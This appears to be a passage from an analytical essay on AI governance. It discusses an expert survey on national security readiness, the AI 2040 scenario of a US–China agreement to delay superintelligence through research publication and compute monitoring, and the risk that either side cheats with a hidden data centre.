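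The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 national security experts, who had urgent concerns about unready government policy, catastrophic risks and the use of AI in nuclear systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, supported the survey. The experts' doubts are some evidence of a problem, since people who work in national security know how their institutions behave, but a general concern about readiness does not indicate whether a response would take three months or three years.

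### A plan to remove the secrets

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisation presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario is therefore weak evidence of what governments are likely to do, but it shows how they might keep a lead small without depending on spies.

Under the plan, the two governments forbid AI systems from rapidly improving AI, and developers publish their research, so a follower can read the leader's methods instead of stealing them. Most further improvement comes from using more computing power, which inspectors can monitor more easily than ideas. In the formula for a lead, the ban keeps s low and publication brings p close to zero.

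Publication would leave the leader with some advantages. A competitor can read about a new model design and use it, but may still lack the leader's very large collection of training tasks or the software written for the leader's chips. Publication would also be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some of their most valuable property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

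The leading country has less reason to accept a deal as its lead grows. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers major concessions for a pause when it is three months behind, and the American president refuses because he thinks he is winning. An agreement would be easier to reach while neither side is sure which will be ahead.

Either side might also cheat by hiding a data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a hidden site with 5% of the computing power available before an agreement could do research about 5% as fast. If the full computing power would have made research run 50 times faster than usual, the hidden site could still run it 2.5 times faster. It could also use everything the honest developers published while keeping its own discoveries secret, like the leader in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument. After a year, it might be about two and a half years of algorithmic progress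 ahead from its own work alone. Inspectors would have months to find it, whereas OpenBrain makes two and a half years of progress in under three weeks.
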